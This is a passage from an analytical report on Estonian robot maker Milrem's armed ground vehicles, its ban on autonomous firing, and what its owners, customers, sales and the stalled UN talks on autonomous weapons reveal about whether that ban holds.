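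Progress at the UN has been slower. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A proposal by seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, to open negotiations on a rulebook failed. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the final text leaves open whether any rules would be binding (The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026)). ABC News reports that advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

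The convention works by consensus, so any one member can also block a treaty in 2028. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a separate process. States used such a process for the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Willing countries could go ahead with a treaty, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

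Idarand's 2023 forecast that no binding agreement was near has proved correct. The period PAX called the "meantime" has now lasted seven years and will last at least two more. Even a treaty would bind states first, and Milrem only if Estonia joined it and wrote it into national law. Until then, existing law, customers' and funders' conditions, and the company's own policy limit what it may build.

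## What Milrem's products, sales and owners show

Milrem has sold armed robots for years, and no known public report describes one choosing a target and firing by itself. The evidence is better for its early vehicles than for recent ones, because reports of the newer sales give weapon ranges, the number of vehicles and factory sites, but seldom mention who fires the weapons.

### Fewer operators, further away

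In 2019 each THeMIS needed two soldiers to operate it, who had to keep it in sight and within 100 metres, as Slijper recorded in PAX's study. Other companies supplied the weapons. In 2016 ST Engineering of Singapore became the first to fit a remote weapon station, a gun mount that a soldier aims and fires from a screen. The European missile maker MBDA added two anti-tank missiles and a machine gun. In September 2019 Raytheon and Lockheed Martin test-fired Javelin missiles from a modified THeMIS called Titan.

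QinetiQ's American arm worked with Milrem to develop Titan. Titan's operating system accepts extra software "to increase its autonomy capability", so a partner could add autonomy that Milrem had not built. The collaboration might also explain why the two companies' bans are so similar, though it does not show that either copied the other.

In 2020 Estonia and the Netherlands jointly bought seven vehicles, three for the Estonian forces and four for a Dutch brigade. In *The Future Belongs to Robotic Systems*, Hankewitz says the weapons on the Dutch vehicles were "of course, under human control". He was Milrem's export director, so the claim comes from the seller, and he does not explain how that control worked. He also says that Milrem installed all the third-party equipment, including the weapons. That makes it harder for the company to argue that it only built the vehicle and that someone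 else developed the gun.

By 2025 the operators could be much further away. In Forces News' *The age of autonomous combat robots arrives with THeMIS uncrewed ground vehicle*, company officials say that a soldier can send THeMIS to a chosen point or order it home along the route it came by. Direct remote control reaches about a mile, and airborne relays or satellites can extend it to hundreds or thousands of miles. Henrik Kotkas, the chief product officer, expects one or two people to control a whole group of vehicles. If the group were armed, that would be far fewer than the nine people Murphy and Burke's formula requires for four armed robots.

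Kotkas also gave the clearest statement of the limit since the policy appeared, saying "the rules are you can't shoot autonomously". He did not say whether he meant Milrem's rules, the customers' or the law. His colleague Raul Rikk, the capability development director, sounded less sure that the limit should last. Rikk said that Russia and China have no such restrictions, and asked whether "we really want" to make a decision every time while an enemy's machines act alone. His question breaks no promise, but the policy demands commitment from staff too, and he was openly questioning whether the West could keep insisting on human control.

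### A claim about autonomous targeting

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call for special oversight of weapons that depend on modern AI. They cite THeMIS as an example with "autonomous navigation and potentially targeting".

They support this with two news items, which provide very little evidence for "potentially". One is the Forces News report, in which Kotkas rules out autonomous shooting. The other is about a US Army laboratory buying a THeMIS for research, and is unlikely to explain how the robot finds targets in Ukraine.

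The word matters because, under their own test, a system needs special oversight only if AI is necessary for it to work and is also involved in targeting or the use of force, even if it only advises a human. A cargo robot that only drives itself would not meet the second condition. They also list THeMIS as a deployed "artillery" vehicle, based on public data up to 2024. According to Santos (2025), in *IAV 2025*, the versions in Ukraine until then carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and cleared mines.

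### Armed vehicles and larger orders

Milrem announced Ukraine's first armed THeMIS in January 2025. It carries the Buria, a remote weapon station with an automatic grenade launcher from the Ukrainian company Frontline. Milrem told Barton (*Grenade launcher RWS integrated onto THeMIS UGV for Ukraine*, 2025) that the system hit targets up to 1,100 metres away in live-fire trials in Ukraine.

A soldier presumably aims and fires the Buria, as with other such stations. Milrem also mentions "target tracking" without explaining it. If a person picks the target and software only keeps the gun pointed at it, the weapon satisfies even the narrow reading of Milrem's ban. An operator can drive the vehicle from 1.5 kilometres away, but the launcher's wired video link reaches only 100 metres, and Barton does not say how the two work together. A drone can also supply the targeting, so the person firing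 may depend on the drone's images.

*Estonian military robot maker weighs production in Ukraine* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) includes a photograph of a more troubling combination, a THeMIS fitted with a launcher for loitering munitions at a London arms fair in 2023. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area before crashing into a target, and some can pick the target themselves. Milrem's 2019 assurance to PAX covered only the vehicle's driving software, not the weapons it launches. The policy does cover payloads, so it would forbid a munition that attacked without meaningful human control, but the photograph's caption does not identify the munition.

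Milrem's orders have grown. Ukraine had 15 of its vehicles when the company announced a record delivery in September 2025 (ASDNews, *Milrem Robotics to Deliver a Record Number of THeMIS UGVs*, 2025). The order is for more than 150, in a Dutch-led programme (EDR Magazine, *Milrem Robotics to deliver over 150 THeMIS UGVs to Ukraine*). In June 2026, Milrem opened a Dutch assembly line with the local firm VDL Defentec (Sprenger, *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*, 2026). Two months later, a fire broke out at Milrem's Tallinn plant, which Estonia blames on arsonists working for Russian intelligence. In November, Rikk told РБК-Україна that all the vehicles would still arrive by the end of the year (*Що відбувається після підпалу на замовлення РФ*, 2026).

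The National (2024) reported that the United Arab Emirates ordered 20 robotic combat vehicles and 40 smaller unmanned ground vehicles for trials. Milrem is also building two prototypes of the eight-wheeled Havoc, currently armed with a 30 mm cannon, under a contract with its owner, EDGE. Sales chief Patrick Shepherd said the Havoc would mainly be used to shoot down drones (Saxena, 2025, *UGVs Are Here to Enhance Soldiers, Not Replace Them*).

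Mandal reports in *EOS, Milrem expand partnership on robotic combat solutions* that Milrem and the Australian weapon maker EOS agreed in February 2026 to explore putting EOS weapon stations on Milrem's vehicles, beginning with THeMIS. In October, Milrem signed a memorandum with Hanwha Defence Australia on making and selling THeMIS in Australia. The memorandum includes an option to put Milrem's autonomy kit into Hanwha's Redback and Huntsman armoured vehicles, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026).

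| Vehicle or deal | What the machine does by itself | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch THeMIS, 2020 | Sources do not say | A human, according to Milrem |
| THeMIS with Buria, 2025 | "Target tracking", unexplained | Presumably a remote operator |
| 150 or more THeMIS for Ukraine | Sources do not say | Sources do not say, or whether any are armed |
| Emirati order, 2024 | Sources do not say | Sources do not say |
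| Havoc prototypes | Navigation | Sources do not say |
| EOS agreement, 2026 | Sources do not say | Presumably a remote operator |
| Hanwha agreement, 2026 | Navigation and "mission execution" | Sources do not say |

"Mission execution" is the vaguest phrase in the table, and it appears beside armed vehicles. It might mean patrolling a route and sending back pictures, but if it ever included firing, the kit could break Milrem's ban. Milrem could clear this up with one sentence explaining what the phrase covers.

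The ban will be harder to apply to Havoc. A gun used against fast drones, like the devices that shoot down anti-tank missiles, may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Whether the ban allows automatic fire therefore depends on how Milrem interprets it. Shepherd says that Milrem's robots should "enhance, not replace" people, but that does not show which interpretation the company would choose.

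### EDGE as owner, partner and customer

EDGE, which the Emirati state owns, bought a majority stake in Milrem in 2023. EDGE Group's announcement, *EDGE Acquires Majority Stake in Milrem Robotics*, says that the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, the founder Kuldar Väärsi and Estonian investors kept minority stakes. It lists the autonomy kit among Milrem's main products and refers to future sharing of technology and expertise, but does not mention the ethics policy.

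Neither company appears to have said since then whether the policy still applies. The page was online in May 2024, and Kotkas's remark suggests the rule against autonomous shooting remained in place after the sale. But a majority owner could change the policy, and the policy doesn't require Milrem to disclose changes.

The takeover alarmed European officials because Milrem led iMUGS, an EU project to design a common architecture for military ground robots, with a grant of about $40 million. *EU scrutinizes Emirati takeover of Estonian robotics firm* (Sprenger, 2023) reports that the European Commission began examining the purchase. Estonia's defence ministry had no role in reviewing the deal because the country's new law on screening foreign investors did not take effect until September.

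Milrem answered that it had set "clear legal boundaries" to keep sensitive EU and NATO intellectual property from EDGE, which declined to comment to Defense News (2023). According to ERR News' *UAE investor buys majority stake in Estonian robotic vehicle manufacturer*, Riho Terras, who chairs Milrem's supervisory board, said background checks had found no reason to refuse the investment. These answers address the fear that European secrets would leak, but not the issue of autonomous weapons. Legal limits on sharing existing designs would not stop EDGE from asking Milrem for a new one.

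EDGE has no known public position on how much control people should keep over weapons. In a deal worth 1.1 billion dirhams, its subsidiary Halcon sold the Emirati forces loitering munitions including the Hunter 2-S, which uses AI to fly coordinated missions in a swarm, according to Zawya. The sale does not show that EDGE rejects human control, because flying in coordination is different from choosing whom to attack. EDGE's chairman, Faisal Al Bannai, said at a talk on the ethics of military AI that countries naturally want the best technology for defence but that people often use it for the wrong purposes (Al Khawaldeh, 2024, *Experts discuss ethics of new tech in defence strategy*).

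Milrem demands that its clients and partners share its commitment, but EDGE has not publicly accepted Milrem's principle. EDGE owns Milrem and is its partner on Havoc, and the state behind EDGE is a large customer. It is also unclear whether Hanwha shares the commitment. In 2019 Slijper listed an armed sentry robot among the South Korean group's autonomous systems and recorded no policy or statement from the group. Either company may have given Milrem private assurances.

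There is some evidence that EDGE lets Milrem make its own decisions. The Emirates keep close ties with Russia, and Gosselin-Malo expected that making robots in Ukraine would put EDGE in a difficult position. Shepherd says the board, including EDGE, has fully backed the company's work there. He is not a neutral source, but the deliveries support his claim.

### Can a supplier bind an army?

Milrem's surest way to limit how customers use its robots is through design. If a robot has no software for choosing targets, Milrem does not have to rely on the customer's promise not to use such software. Contracts can add limits, and Milrem could in principle enforce them to some extent by withholding after-sales support from a customer who broke the terms. It sends engineers to Ukraine to repair damaged vehicles, for example, but they also teach Ukrainian soldiers to maintain the robots themselves,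 which makes the soldiers less dependent on that support.

Estonia's export controls constrain Milrem more than its ethics page does, because the country's Strategic Goods Commission can refuse a sale. Milrem's spokesman pointed out that the commission must approve certain exports, including those to "non-allied partners" such as the Emirates.

Production abroad weakens these controls. The Hanwha agreement covers technology transfer and the fitting of payloads for customers in the region. In the same month, Milrem chose Chugach Alaska Corporation to assemble, maintain and configure its vehicles in the United States, according to 商傳媒's *Milrem Robotics攜手Chugach 在美打造無人軍事系統產線* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The partners also hope to sell to allied armies through Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government arranges the sale. Milrem might then have no direct contract with the army that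 uses its robots.

The American AI company Anthropic did press a military customer, seeking assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

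The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

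The comparison is only partly fair to Milrem. Anthropic wanted to limit what a customer did with a finished product, whereas Milrem's ban limits what Milrem develops, which requires no army's consent. Milrem's demand on its clients is closer to Anthropic's position. If Milrem enforced that demand with a software lock that only the company could open, a buyer might object to the lock for the same reason the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's influence. This matters more now that Milrem is seeking American defence contracts.

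### Changes after delivery

Sales reports describe robots as they leave the factory, so they would not show whether a Ukrainian unit had later connected a THeMIS gun to its own target-recognition software. The unit would have strong reason to keep this secret, and Milrem might not find out. Forces News reports that operators in Ukraine already use technology that lets them control several robots and drones at once, but does not say who supplied the technology.

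The contracts are also confidential. They might forbid autonomous firing more strictly than the public policy does, or leave the matter entirely to the customer.

The lack of any reported autonomous attack is also weak evidence so far. According to Shepherd, Ukraine has used the first 15 vehicles for more than 10,000 combat hours, but those were unarmed cargo and mine-clearing versions. The armed version was still in trials in August 2025.
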